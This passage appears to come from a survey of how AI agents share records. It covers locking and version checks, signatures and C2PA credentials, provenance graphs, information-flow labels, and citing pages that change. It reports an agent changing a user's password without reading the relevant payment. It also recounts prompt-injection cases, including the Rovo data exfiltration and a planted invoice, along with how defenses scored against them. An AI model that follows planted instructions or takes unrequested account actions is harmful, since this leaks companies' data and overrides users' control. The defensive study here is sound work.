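Each rejection therefore cost about one repeated attempt, and if the software rejected one attempt in ten, the agents used about 11% more tokens.

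Lyu and colleagues found that locking and restarts removed nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel. This is compatible with Khan's results because the tests differed in how often agents conflicted and how much work they lost as a result. Every pair of tasks in Lyu's tests was designed to conflict, and a conflict could make an agent lose all its work on a task. Khan's formula suggests the same conclusion for such cases, since the cost roughly doubles as a approaches 100%.

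Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes and has a one in ten chance of a conflict at the end. If it has to start again, it loses 4 minutes on average. If it can repeat just the last minute of work, as with STORM, it loses an average of 6 seconds. STORM's runs averaged nearly 50 minutes per repository, so checks on individual writes appear practical for long tasks. Khan's timed sessions on GPT-4o took 5 to 9 seconds and the server example took about a minute, so neither study measured the effect of losing an hour's work.

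The main drawback of locking is the wait it imposes on others, which token counts don't measure. The wait is harder to justify when some of those waiting are human. If an agent locked the refund limit for 40 minutes while reasoning about it, a finance manager could not correct the limit, and other agents would keep paying refunds under the old one.

Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither locking nor optimistic control is better in general, and that the choice depends on how often agents conflict and whether waiting or repeating work is worse. For wikis, tickets and documents, though, the evidence mostly favors optimistic control, with a version check on each write. Agents spend most of their time reading and thinking, and locking a page for that long makes little sense. If a failed version check returns the new text, little work is lost and nobody has to wait. Locks remain useful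 for claiming a task and for very short steps, such as looking up a limit and paying a refund in one operation.

### Emails and payments

None of these methods can undo an email or a payment. If a version check fails after the flight agent has paid the airline, the software can discard the agent's notes, but the airline still has the money. Somebody can take a new action, such as cancelling the booking or sending a correction, but the cancellation may carry a fee and the recipient may see the correction too late.

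Software can at best hold such actions back. CoAgent marks tools that send outside email or make payments as unrecoverable, and does not run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. *Cordon* (2026) holds outside effects until the whole task passes its checks. *Atomix* (2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. It groups such steps and makes their effects permanent only when the software determines that the group can go ahead.

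*MemTX* (2026) applies the same idea to what agents believe. An agent that has concluded a customer is owed a refund must commit that conclusion to a shared memory, where the software checks it for conflicts. Until then, the software blocks the refund and tells the agent why. Reversible actions go ahead without this check.

Delaying an action gives other agents time to report a change, but the delay has to end. In Khan's example, the software could hold the booking until the agent changing the date had finished, and the flight agent would then book 21 June. If the traveller changed the date again the next morning, the flight would already be paid for.

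## What do provenance standards prove about a document?

A version check depends on the system that stores the record. When a wiki shows that the finance manager saved revision 42 at 10:02, an agent has no independent way to confirm the name, the time or the text. Provenance standards are meant to provide one by attaching a description of the text's origin, often with a digital signature, so that a reader can check parts of its history without trusting everyone who handled it.

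### Four claims that people often confuse

To make a digital signature, the signer's software combines the text with a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The check fails if the text has changed or if someone used a different private key. When it succeeds, people tend to conclude that the document is sound, which could mean any of four things:

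- The text is unchanged since someone signed it.
- A particular party signed it.
- It is the latest revision.
- It is true.

A valid signature is good evidence that the text is unchanged and that someone with a particular key signed it. A content hash alone can show only that the text is unchanged, and only if the reader got the hash from somewhere a dishonest editor could not also alter.

A signature cannot show that a revision is the latest. Let t(r) be the time when someone saved revision r. At a later time t, revision r is still the latest only if:

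there is no revision r′ of the same record with t(r) < t(r′) ≤ t

A signature doesn't cover edits made after signing. If the finance manager had signed revision 41 when she saved it, her signature on that revision would still have been valid at 10:05, three minutes after she replaced the $200 limit.

A signature doesn't prove that a text is true, though for some texts it comes close. A refund limit is whatever the person in charge of refunds decides, so her signature on the current policy is nearly all the proof an agent needs. But an engineer could in good faith sign a page reporting that last night's backup succeeded when it had failed.

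### One wiki edit in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a common vocabulary for describing where things come from. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its data model, which has three main types. An entity is a thing, such as one revision of a page. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, is responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence. A PROV agent can be a person, such as a finance manager, or a program.

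Her edit at 10:02 looks like this in PROV:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| entity(revision 41), entity(revision 42) | There are two saved texts |
| activity(edit), agent(finance manager) | There is an edit and a person |
| used(edit, revision 41) | The edit started from revision 41 |
| wasGeneratedBy(revision 42, edit, 10:02) | The edit produced revision 42 at 10:02 |
| wasAssociatedWith(edit, finance manager) | She was responsible for the edit |
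| wasAttributedTo(revision 42, finance manager) | She is responsible for the new text |
| wasDerivedFrom(revision 42, revision 41) | The new text came from the old one |

If an AI agent edits a page on someone's instructions, a PROV record can associate the edit with the agent and show that the agent acted on that person's behalf. A page history that stores only one username per edit can't record both. PROV can also treat the page itself as an entity, and each revision as a more specific version of it.

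A PROV record proves nothing by itself. PROV does not require a signature, so someone who had raised the limit dishonestly could write an equally tidy record that named the finance manager as the editor. Signing the record would show who vouched for it and that nobody had changed it since, but not that revision 42 was the latest, because someone could have made a later edit without recording it.

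### PROV for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents. Existing tools often log an agent's prompts and responses separately from the rest of the work, which makes it hard to trace the effects of a bad answer. PROV-AGENT puts both in one graph, where each tool use or model call is an activity and each prompt or response is an entity. The researchers built it into Flowcept, an open-source program for recording provenance. A developer marks a tool with one line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper, and Flowcept records the inputs and outputs.

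They tried it on a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for the next layers, and a scoring program rates each option. An agent using GPT-4o then picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one mistake can spread through a print that may have thousands of layers. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not yet ready.

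Souza and colleagues showed how the graph could answer five kinds of query:

- What is the full history of a decision, back to the first sensor data?
- Which options did the agent have for layer 2, and why did it choose as it did?
- What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did faulty data come from, and where did it go?

The researchers demonstrated the graph but did not measure how much faster people found errors with it, or how much recording slowed the work. Someone also has to notice that a decision was wrong before tracing it.

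For shared records, the most useful query traces bad data forward. A company that discovered a false refund limit could list every payment that came after an agent read it. Concord, the system for repairing stale text, leaves open the problem of plans and conclusions an agent had drawn from the old text. A provenance graph could help by finding them.

However, the graph shows what was in a prompt, not what the model relied on. Prompts usually include all earlier tool results, so a complete record would link each decision to nearly every page the agent had read, and the list of suspect payments could be very long. The record also needs the wiki's revision number, which it will contain only if the tool returned it.

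### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals, takes a different approach and makes signatures central. Its standard is best known for photographs and video but also covers documents. C2PA (2026) describes the signed record, called a Content Credential or manifest, in version 2.3 of its specification. Suppose the finance manager exports her refund policy as a PDF from software that supports the standard. The software would do the following:

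1. It collects assertions, which are statements about the file. A list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", is compulsory.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space where the credential will go, and stores the hash in another compulsory assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim, preferably adding a time-stamp from an independent authority.
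5. It puts the assertions, claim and signature in the file or stores them separately.

Let F be the file without the excluded parts, h the stored hash of F, and a₁, …, aₙ the assertions. Leaving aside checks on the signer's certificate, the credential is valid if:

the signature matches the claim, hash(aᵢ) = the value in the claim for every i, and hash(F) = h

If someone changes $100 to $1,000 in the PDF, the file's hash no longer matches the hash stored in the assertion. If they also replace the stored hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim. If they then update the claim to match, the signature check fails.

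C2PA lists the parts of a file that its hash leaves out, and the hash covers everything else. According to its implementation guidance, it does this because developers traditionally listed the parts to cover, and people found ways to add content outside those parts that changed what a viewer saw.

A credential can also list ingredients, the earlier files and other material that went into the current one. C2PA (2025), replying to common criticisms, divides these into parents, components and inputs. For the new policy, the previous version would be the parent, a chart pasted from a spreadsheet a component, and a prompt given to an AI model an input. The software checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result, so a later reader can trace the file's history.

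The time-stamp shows that the file and its credential existed at a certain moment. It also lets the credential remain valid after the signer's certificate expires. This is useful in an archive, but an old policy's credential may never expire as a result. The credential for revision 41 would not show that the limit had changed.

C2PA's guidance recommends reading every assertion as "Signer asserts that…", because the standard does not establish whether assertions are true. In the guidance's example, a photograph's location is said to have come from the camera's GPS receiver, but without further evidence the reader has "only the Signer's good word" for that.

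### Who is the signer?

The signer is often not the author. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA's official list of trusted certificates has covered hardware and software. A valid credential on the refund policy might therefore show which program produced the file but not who set the limit. People and organisations can add a separately signed identity assertion. A company can also issue certificates to its own employees and configure its software to trust those certificates. C2PA suggests this for an insurer's internal claims documents, and it would also suit a refund policy well.

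The signing software may also include statements that the signer does not vouch for. The claim lists assertions the signer "created" separately from those "gathered" from elsewhere. An agent that treats both lists as the signer's word gives the gathered assertions too much weight.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer was the first to publish something. In one of C2PA's examples, an old video of civil unrest reappears years later with a new signer's credential, presented as evidence of a recent event. A news producer finds the original credential, with its earlier time-stamp, only because they are suspicious enough to search a repository, and then decides not to trust the new one.

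Finally, a signature's reliability depends on whoever controls the key. C2PA warns that people who obtain a signing key, or misuse a system that signs for its users, can give any file false provenance credentials that pass every check. If a wiki signed each revision automatically, for example, it would also sign a dishonest editor's change raising the refund limit to $2,000.

### Copied, edited and stripped text

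Version 1.4 of the standard, in November 2023, added a place for credentials in word processor files, including the formats used by Microsoft Office and OpenDocument. Version 2.3 added plain text. Version 2.4 offers three methods for text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* by Encypher, a company that helped write the text standard.

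| Kind of text | Where the credential goes |
|---|---|
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end |
| Source code, configuration files and other structured text | In a comment or header, as a link or in full |
| Web pages | In the page's hidden header, as a link or in full |

The invisible characters let the credential stay with text that people copy from one program to another. To check the credential, software removes those characters, converts the remaining text to a standard encoding, and computes a hash, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a code library. The conversion keeps the check from failing over harmless differences, such as two encodings of the same accented letter. For structured text, the check uses the file's exact bytes, so it would fail even if a program changed only the line endings.

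A partial copy of a plain text loses the credential if it leaves out the end, where the credential is stored. A copy of only the last paragraph keeps the credential, but the credential no longer matches the text. Copying the visible words from a web page also loses the credential, because it is in the page's hidden header.

Any edit to the text invalidates the credential, and the failed check does not show whether someone fixed a typo or changed the refund limit. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new credential and list the old version as its parent. Other software may leave the broken credential in place or delete it.

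A text whose credential was removed looks the same as one that never had a credential. Many platforms routinely strip credentials from the files they handle, so a missing one usually has a harmless explanation. An agent can treat a missing credential as a warning only if its developer knows that the page should have one.

C2PA offers a partial remedy by letting a publisher keep a copy of the credential in a repository. Software can look it up later through a watermark hidden in the content or through a fingerprint, a value designed to match near-duplicates as well as exact copies. C2PA recommends that a person check fingerprint matches. This check would matter a great deal for a refund policy whose revisions 41 and 42 differ by one number, because a fingerprint might find the credential for the wrong revision. Checking the exact hash afterwards would expose the mistake.

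Some specialists in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, object to the plain-text method. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that it breaks Unicode's rules by storing data in valid characters that exist only to select variants of the visible character before them. They suggest that the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, may have made such a scheme seem urgent. They accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. Their paper was background for a discussion and does not represent a decision by Unicode. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard still includes the method, but only for cases where no other method is feasible.

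An agent's software would have to check a credential before passing the text to the model. Tools that turn web pages into plain text usually drop the hidden header. Software that removes invisible characters to guard against hidden instructions would also remove a plain-text credential.

### Signed commits and append-only logs

Git records an author's name with every commit, but the name is only text that the author's computer supplies. A signed commit adds evidence of whose key was used to sign it. Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so one signature covers the current text and its whole history. Someone who wanted to change last March's version of a policy would have to replace every later commit, and the old signatures would not be valid for the new ones.

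Even so, an agent with an old copy of the repository would find a valid signature on an old commit. The repository's owner could also show different people different histories, each properly signed.

An append-only transparency log makes that kind of deception easier to catch. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Similar proofs show that today's log contains all of yesterday's. If independent auditors compare the roots they receive, they will notice if the operator removes an entry or shows them different logs.

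Encypher's own software package shows how commits and logs can work together. Its page on the Python Package Index gives a hash of the download, the commit and automated workflow that produced it, and an entry number in the public log run by the Sigstore project. A user can use this provenance record to check that the package came from that commit, but not to judge whether the code is any good.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has generalised this idea under the name SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) specifies how an issuer signs a statement about a product, such as software, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, records it in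 the log, and returns a receipt. The IETF compares this to having a document notarised. Like a notary, a transparency service can confirm who signed a statement without knowing whether it is true.

The IETF drafters argued that reputable issuers would review their statements carefully before signing, because auditors could inspect those statements. One reviewer of an IETF draft asked what makes an issuer or a service "reputable". The question is fair because a log preserves careless statements as well as careful ones, though it makes both hard to disown later.

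The IETF has published the SCITT architecture on its standards track as RFC 9943. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes the matching interface for software, which was still a draft in May 2026. SCITT is for supply chains, so using it for a company's policies would be a new application.

The table compares these methods with an ordinary page history.

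| Method | Unchanged? | Who signed? | Latest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV record | Only with a separate signature | Only with a separate signature | No | No |
| Content Credential | Yes | Yes, but often a program | No | No |
| Signed commit | Yes | Yes, the key's holder | No | No |
| SCITT receipt | Yes, if the statement includes the text's hash | Yes, the issuer | No | No |
| Wiki page history | If the reader trusts the operator | No, but it names the editor | Yes, if the reader trusts the operator | No |

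The page history gives the weakest proof of origin of the five, but it is the only one that directly shows which revision is the latest. A transparency log could also show this if the company registered every revision promptly and the agent searched the log each time. A receipt alone is not enough, because the receipt for revision 41 remains valid after the company registers revision 42.

### What office software supports

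Support for signing is best where people already work with files. PDF has allowed certificate-based signatures since 2000, according to C2PA. Microsoft Word and LibreOffice can also sign a finished document, and editing it afterwards invalidates or removes the signature. The C2PA standard allows credentials in Word files, but this doesn't mean that Word adds them to the documents people write. Buyers can check C2PA's published list of conforming products.

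Git supports signed commits, and GitHub marks those it can verify. GitHub usually uses its own key to sign commits made through its website. That signature shows that GitHub accepted the change from a logged-in account, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with a key that only the author holds.

Wikis, ticket systems and chat services provide weaker evidence of where text came from. MediaWiki can supply a hash of each revision, but the hash comes from the same server as the text. The histories in Confluence, Jira and Slack also depend on the operator's database and don't give readers signatures to check. Jira Cloud's history tab omits edits to comments, so a signature on that history would not cover comments, which are the text most likely to contain instructions for an agent.

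A company that wants signed policies today can keep them in a Git repository and copy them to the wiki for people to read. The agent should then read the repository, because anyone who can edit the wiki could change the copy.

### Can anyone sign a page that changes every hour?

Signatures suit a photograph or a contract better than a wiki page. C2PA's guidance partly supports this. It recommends creating credentials as infrequently as possible, and only at significant events, such as when someone first makes a file or exports it from an editing program. Signing takes computation and may require contacting online services, and a file with fewer credentials is easier to check.

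The history also grows with each edit. If people edited a page eight times every working day and each new credential kept all the earlier ones, the page would carry about 2,000 of them after a year. C2PA allows gaps in the history. If software without C2PA support edits a file, someone can add a new credential later, and readers then have to trust that signer about any changes made in between.

Frequent signing is technically possible. Version 2.3 of the standard covers live video, and one of its methods adds a manifest to each segment. Unlike a wiki page, though, a video segment doesn't change after the broadcaster sends it. PROV and SCITT fit changing pages more easily, because they can describe each revision separately without adding anything to the page. Someone still has to create those descriptions and, for SCITT, sign them.

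Signing only at significant events may be an advantage for agents. An agent that issues refunds needs the last text that the finance manager approved, not a signature on every small correction. If she signed revision 41 and someone else raised the refund limit to $2,000 in revision 42, the agent could reject the unsigned revision and use revision 41. The software would have to require her signature in particular, since a valid signature from any other employee would prove much less.

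The agent would still need to know whether she had signed anything newer. C2PA already handles a similar problem with signing certificates, which the issuer may have to cancel early. It recommends that the signing software obtain a dated statement from the certificate's issuer that the certificate is still valid. A wiki could likewise issue a signed, dated statement naming a page's latest approved revision, although the statement could go out of date before the agent paid.

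## Can an agent keep track of who wrote each part of what it reads?

A signature on a refund policy covers the whole page, but most pages have several authors. Suppose a support worker wrote the list of exceptions two years ago, the finance manager set the limit in revision 42, and a contractor corrected a spelling mistake in revision 43. The page history lists the latest editor as the contractor, who wrote almost none of the text and has no authority over refunds.

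Software can often work out who added each line by comparing revisions, and Git has a command for this. This doesn't always identify who wrote the line, because a Confluence version may combine several people's edits, and whoever added a line may have pasted it from a customer's email.

The people and programs that write to a ticket often have very different rights. A customer writes the description, support staff write the comments, and a program sets the status. Any of these can affect what an agent does next, but the company would not let the customer approve a refund.

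### Where the names go

When an agent fetches a ticket, all of this text usually arrives together. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent's context is usually a list of messages, each with the role "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool". Everything a tool returns has the role "tool", so a customer's complaint and a manager's decision look equally official. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, most agents give equal weight to every comment and issue description.

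A tool can include the authors' names, but to the model these are just more text. A customer could write "approved by the finance manager" in a ticket. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this claimed provenance and contrasts it with authenticated provenance, which software establishes outside the text. The paper also shows why a cleverer model can't close the gap. Let T be the text that the model reads, and suppose that either person could have produced it:

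P(T | manager wrote it) > 0 and P(T | customer wrote it) > 0

No rule based only on T can then reliably identify which of them wrote it. The remedy is to attach a tag that the customer cannot forge and have software check it outside the model's context.

### The Rovo disclosure

Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant for Jira and Confluence. The security company PromptArmor reported in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026) that instructions hidden in a document could make Rovo collect a company's tickets and pages and send them to an outside server. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document that someone else had written and asked Rovo for help organising tickets. PromptArmor warned that support tickets and other outside content could also carry such instructions.

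Rovo acted with the signed-in user's permissions, so it could reach only data that this user could already open (The Hacker News, 2026). The person who wrote the document had no access to the company's tickets, and the user had never asked Rovo to send them anywhere. Atlassian's permissions determined what the user could read, but nothing checked whose text had led to the request.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May, and Atlassian assigned a case number two days later. PromptArmor says it heard nothing more, despite following up in June and July, and that Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. The Hacker News could not confirm a later fix. On 8 July, Atlassian fixed a separate flaw that another security company, Varonis, had found in links that open Rovo. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reported that anyone had exploited either flaw against a real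 organisation.

### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control, an old security technique, could have helped here. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before an action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that applies this technique to agents.

The simplest labels are "trusted" (T) and "untrusted" (U), and anything made from both is untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written a text. If W(x) is that list for a text x, then a text made from x and y has the label:

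W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

If Ann and Ben can edit one page, and Ben and Carla can edit another, a summary of both has the label {Ann, Ben, Carla}. Secrecy labels instead keep only the people who may read both pages. If only Ann and Ben may read the first page, and only Ben and Carla the second, then only Ben may read the summary. A rule that data may go only to its permitted readers should have stopped Rovo from sending tickets to an outside server.

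A list of possible writers doesn't show who wrote a line. If 500 employees can edit a wiki, every page has 500 possible writers. Labelling smaller pieces helps, and FIDES can label each field of a tool's result separately. For example, a mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, so software could trust the address but not the message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes deciding how finely to divide a text as an open challenge. It also warns of "label explosion", in which all data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

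Language models make this worse, because anything in the context may influence the output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read, and a single customer comment would make all the agent's later work untrusted. Three systems reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions:

- CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has one model write a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot change the program. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has rules that use these records.
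- Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) replaces untrusted text with a placeholder and keeps a record of its source and owner. As Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, explain, a second agent with few permissions reads the text itself. If the text is about to affect a sensitive action, the user gets an alert that shows the text and its origin.
- FIDES hides a text only if it is less trusted than what the model has already read. The model can choose to open it, but then loses the right to take some actions.

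### From a ticket to a blocked refund

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, labeled user-written text in issues as untrusted and the site's own buttons and fields as trusted, using a simulated copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site. Similar labels could work on a refund ticket. Suppose a customer writes that they are owed $150, and a support manager asks an agent to settle the ticket.

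1. The tool returns the ticket with the label T on its number and U on the customer's description.
2. The software stores the description in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name, so its context stays trusted.
3. The main model asks an isolated model to find the amount. The answer, 150, goes into a second variable and inherits the label U.
4. The main model requests a refund and gives the second variable as the amount.
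5. The software fills in 150 and compares the labels with the refund tool's policy.

Let ℓ be the label on the decision to use the tool, and ℓᵢ the label on the i-th value passed to it. Let π and πᵢ be the least trusted labels that the policy accepts for each. Writing ⊑ for "at least as trusted as", the rule is:

allow the action ⇔ ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i

The decision is labeled T because it came from the manager's request. The amount is labeled U, so if the policy requires a trusted amount, the software blocks the refund. It would do this even if $150 were correct and the ticket contained no hidden instruction.

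Someone has to write a sensible policy for each tool. Costa and colleagues suggest that when an agent sends a message, the body could come from an untrusted web search but the recipient could not. An untrusted body can still mislead people. In one of their examples, an instruction in an email causes the isolated model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to a colleague.

When the software blocks an action, it can ask a person to approve the action. PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can also ask a person to vouch for a text before the main model reads it. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can then vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Vouching covers the whole email, so the person needs to read it carefully.

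### The cost in unfinished tasks

Researchers have tested several of these systems on AgentDojo, the set of 97 simulated office tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used. None of the attacks in the table's tests succeeded with the protection on.

| System | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| PFI | 81% | 62% |
| SPA | 53% | 29% |

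The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, such as banking and travel. SPA's 53% comes from the same system with its label checks switched off, not from an ordinary agent. The tests also used different models, and Kim and colleagues changed some of the tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% for FIDES and CaMeL together.

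The perfect security scores depend on generous assumptions. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful if PFI alerted the user, even though the user might still have clicked "approve". PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call. It also took 63% longer than an ordinary agent and used 91% more tokens.

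Some of the lost tasks are ones the systems are meant to block. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other tasks failed because the model handled the hidden text badly. Such errors caused 76% of the 108 failures that Kim and colleagues examined, and better models should make fewer of them. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

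Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair, because many ordinary agents must ask a person before every action with consequences. They counted only the tasks that an agent finished without needing anyone's approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. This is a good argument for companies that already require approvals, but a company that lets its agents act freely would still see them finish fewer tasks with either system.

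PRUDENTIA did best in the GitLab test. Attackers diverted ordinary agents in 14.6–29.2% of the 48 cases, depending on the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the agents only had to post a comment or upvote a post, so they never needed to read the untrusted text, whereas an agent settling a refund has to use what the customer wrote.

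Labels can also disappear between tasks. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that, on Monday, saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its label, and the planning model receives only a description of it. In tests that spanned several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the checks cut completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. *MemLineage* proposes signing the stored labels so that any change to them can be detected.

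### When agents write to a common store

Agents also leave notes and conclusions for one another in shared memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "provenance collapse" for the inability to trace a stored fact to its origin. For example, an agent might find a refund limit in shared memory with no record of who wrote it, when, or which page it came from.

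The researchers tested MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, with 50 chains of four entries each: an observation about a fault, a hypothesis, a fix and a check. Each entry stored the identifier of the one before. The researchers rebuilt all 50 chains with the right writer at every step, and a typical step took 0.29 seconds.

This shows that a store can preserve origins if it receives them. The test program supplied every link, but a working agent might save a conclusion without saying where it came from. The researchers did not compare MemClaw with a store that keeps no provenance, so the results do not show how often origins get lost.

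A separate test checked whether MemClaw could replace old facts. When it accepted two conflicting entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries before it could compare them, mostly because they looked like duplicates. Repetitive test sentences explain some of these rejections, but the rest point to a real problem. "The limit is $200" and "the limit is $100" are nearly identical, so a duplicate filter could discard the finance manager's correction and keep the old limit.

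Claims can also change as agents pass them on. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sent claims through chains of five stages. When agents passed on only the text, meanings shifted and unsupported details built up. Both problems shrank when each claim came with a separate record of its source, its evidence and how well the evidence supported it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, calls provenance for agents' memory underdeveloped. It recommends that each stored item include its source, when it was written and its update history.

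If that information is gone, the wording of the text may still help show who wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes that each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its wording, so that an auditor with the key can work out who wrote each passage. This doesn't work for text written by people, or by agents that didn't use the method when they wrote.

### Five pages and one guess

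A weak claim can look well supported when its origin is lost. Suppose one agent guesses in a ticket that refunds take five days. A second agent copies this to the wiki, and a third repeats it in a handover note. A fourth agent then finds three records that agree, but this is circular sourcing, because all three rest on the first agent's guess.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 made-up claims of this kind. For each claim, a model read five pages that all went back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing when a town was founded. Seven models presented the claims as established fact in 29–96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did worst. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in at most 5% of cases. These five also accepted 79–100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so they were not simply cautious about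 everything.

Some of the good scores came from noticing doubtful wording. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, only the citations showed that the pages shared an origin. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet then accepted most of the weakly sourced claims. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus treated claims with one shared origin very differently from claims with two independent origins. Neutral wording is probably the more realistic test for a company wiki, where a wrong figure is seldom marked as a guess.

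The study also tested what happens when one model relies on another's text. When asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o judged 97 of the 100 weak claims correctly. But its written summaries did not convey those judgements, and when the next step received only the summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement to the summary as a label reduced this to 3.

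A correct verdict on the sources helped GPT-4o-mini more than the full citation graph did. The model still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims when it had the graph, but none when it had the verdict. Agents that write to a shared record could therefore add a field showing how well supported each claim is. The claims and pages in this study were artificial, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead one another in real offices.

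### Trusted, but wrong or out of date

The main objection to labels is that they show whom to trust, but not whether that person is right or whether the text is current. In the original refund example, if the finance manager had also written revision 41, an agent still working from it at 10:05 could refund $150 without breaking any rule about labels.

GitHub's integrity filtering, already available for agents in its automated workflows, has similar limits. It assigns each issue, comment and code change a trust level based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed the item. It then hides from the agent anything below the level the agent's developer chose. But GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, comments posted from that account still count as approved.

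The levels also do little to distinguish between people inside a company, because GitHub treats everything in a private repository as at least approved. A finance manager and a contractor would have the same standing there unless someone added special rules. The filter applies to whole items, so it works better for a comment with one author than for a wiki page with twenty.

The designers mostly accept the objection. Kolluri and colleagues say that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against a model's own mistakes. Costa and colleagues found such a mistake in a banking task that asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The checks passed because the agent had used only trusted data.

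Some designs add a check on the content. PFI's alerts show the user the text as well as its source, so someone who knows the policy might spot a wrong figure. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which covers wikis that language models compile and maintain, gives a claim one grade and the way it was passed on another. *MAP-Graph* (2026) scores items in shared memory by their ancestry and checks them when an agent is about to act, but an item that scores well can still be wrong.

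If a policy may be out of date, the agent also needs to check its version when it pays a refund. If it rereads the page and finds a limit of $100 from the finance manager, it can use the new limit. If it finds $2,000 from someone with no authority over refunds, it can stop and ask. Neither the version check nor the author check would detect that the finance manager typed $1,000 when she meant $100.

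## How should an agent cite a source that may change?

When a page may change, a useful citation has to identify the text the agent read as well as the page. Suppose an agent refunds $150 after reading a refund policy that sets the limit at $200. Someone later asks why, and the agent links to the policy. If the limit on the page is now $100, the agent will appear to have misread it.

### How often do cited pages vanish or change?

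Link rot is when an address no longer leads to a page. Content drift, when the page is still there but its text has changed, is harder to measure because researchers need an old copy to compare with the new one.

The best-known figures on drift come from academic papers. In 2014, Klein and colleagues found that one in five scientific articles suffered from "reference rot", which covers both link rot and drift. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarises two later studies. In 2016, Jones and colleagues found that more than 75% of references to web pages led to content that had changed since the citation. In 2017, Massicotte and Botter found link rot in 23% of references in one university's theses, and drift in about 50%. These figures don't show how many citations had become wrong, because a changed page may still contain the sentence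 the author relied on.

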